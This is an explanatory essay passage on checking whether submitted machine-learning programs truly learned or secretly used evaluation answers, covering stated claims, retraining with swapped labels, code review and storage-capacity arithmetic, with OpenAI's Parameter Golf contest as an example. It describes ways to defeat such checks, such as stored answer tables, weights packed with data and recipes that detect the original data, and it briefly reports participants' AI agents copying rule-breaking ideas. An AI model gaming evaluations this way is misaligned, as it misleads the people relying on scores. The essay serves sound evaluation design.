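**Whether the authors used evaluation answers** determines how far the official score can be trusted as an estimate of accuracy on new inputs. A rule against using them allows a nearest-neighbour model of the training data and rejects the same code with evaluation answers in its table. It can also matter when the answers are used. Parameter Golf was an OpenAI contest to build a small language model that predicts unseen text. In its guide, CodeSOTA warns participants not to train on the evaluation text before it has been graded. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* highlights a valid entry that scored each piece of text before adapting to it. But the rule also allows a handwritten formula, and it would reject the hybrid if the evaluation set were the grid, even though the hybrid is meant to reproduce the grid.

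**What the author claimed** is the fairest basis for an accusation of dishonesty. By this standard, the hybrid was described honestly and the pet-adoption entry was not, even though the two have similar structures. The standard also protects users, who rely on the description when deciding what to do with a program. But if authors can choose their own wording, they can make claims that fit almost anything, such as "a data-driven predictor", and scores are hard to compare between programs with different claims.

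The evaluator should therefore write the claim that every author must accept. For a contest between learning methods, the claim could be "A generic training algorithm produced this program from the supplied training data, and neither the program nor its training used the evaluation answers." This claim includes the other two criteria. If only accuracy matters, the evaluator can drop the condition about training and allow formulas.

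### Retraining from the submitted recipe

When the evaluator reruns the author's training code to check a claim about training, the machine shouldn't contain the evaluation answers. OpenAI independently reproduced every record-setting entry on the Parameter Golf leaderboard, which was practical because the rules limited training to ten minutes on eight H100 chips. For a model that took months to train, the evaluator might only be able to reproduce a smaller version or part of the run.

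Reproducing the program isn't enough if the recipe itself contains the answers, because a script that writes out a stored table will produce the same table every time. The evaluator can test for this by changing the training answers. In the running example, they could keep the training inputs and replace each answer with x². A least-squares fit of a degree-five polynomial would then return 0.1225 at x = 0.35, which is correct. A script with a stored sine table or a built-in sine formula would still return something close to its old answer. A recipe could defeat this test too by detecting the original data and behaving differently on it, so the evaluator should also read the code.

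### Reading the code

Someone reading the code can immediately spot a handwritten sine formula, which no probe can expose. They can also see where a program gets its stored values. Papailiopoulos offers a useful rule for transformers, which is that the code that runs the model should also work for a different task with different weights. If the code contains steps specific to addition, such as carrying digits, then the code is doing the addition instead of the model.

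The weights are much harder to interpret. A developer can set them by hand, as the ten-parameter adder shows, and an evaluator may not be able to tell from the values alone whether they came from a training algorithm. The evaluator needs the training run to determine that.

Reading every submission also takes time. Parameter Golf received more than 2,000 entries in eight weeks, sometimes hundreds in a day. OpenAI used an AI triage bot to flag entries for human review, partly because participants' agents sometimes copied high-scoring ideas that broke the rules.

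### Counting the storage

The size of a program limits how many unrelated answers it can store. A model with 1,000 32-bit parameters holds 32,000 bits, but storing 10,000 independent 32-bit answers would take 320,000. The parameters have at most 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, and there are 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of answers, so no encoding can fit every list. At best, the model could store 1,000 of the answers exactly.

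The result depends on how precise each answer has to be:

| Type of answer | Bits needed for 10,000 independent answers | Fits in 32,000 bits? |
|---|---|---|
| A 32-bit number | 320,000 | No |
| A number from −1 to 1, to within 0.05 | about 43,000 | No |
| Yes or no | 10,000 | Yes |

The evaluator has to count everything the program can read, because a table can be stored in the code or in a separate file. Parameter Golf limited the combined size of the code and the compressed model to 16,000,000 bytes. Any outside data the model needs during evaluation counts towards this limit, and the program can't use the network, according to the contest's FAQ entry *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*

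The answers also have to be independent. Ten thousand values of sin(2πx) aren't, and a 24-row table with linear interpolation can reproduce them all to within 0.01. Nor does a program's small size show that it learned anything. Nobody trained the ten-parameter adder, yet its weights hold at most 640 bits at double precision, far too few to store a table of 10²⁰ sums.

Trained networks store much less than their parameters could hold. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained language models on random data, which contains no patterns to learn, and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 for its small transformers. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 1,000-parameter model would hold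 the equivalent of about 110 independent 32-bit answers.

These figures are relevant if the evaluator suspects that a model memorised answers during ordinary training. But somebody who deliberately packs a table into the weights can use all 32 bits of every parameter, so to rule out a hidden table, the evaluator should count all 32 bits per parameter.

For the double-parton hybrid, comparing the number of values with the storage available provides evidence that off-grid probes can't. The network supplies about 550 million values within the tolerance, but its parameters hold only 5.3 million bits, or about one bit per hundred values. Even with the much smaller table of single-particle distributions that the program also reads, that is far too little space to store the values separately, so the network must be computing most of them from patterns they share.
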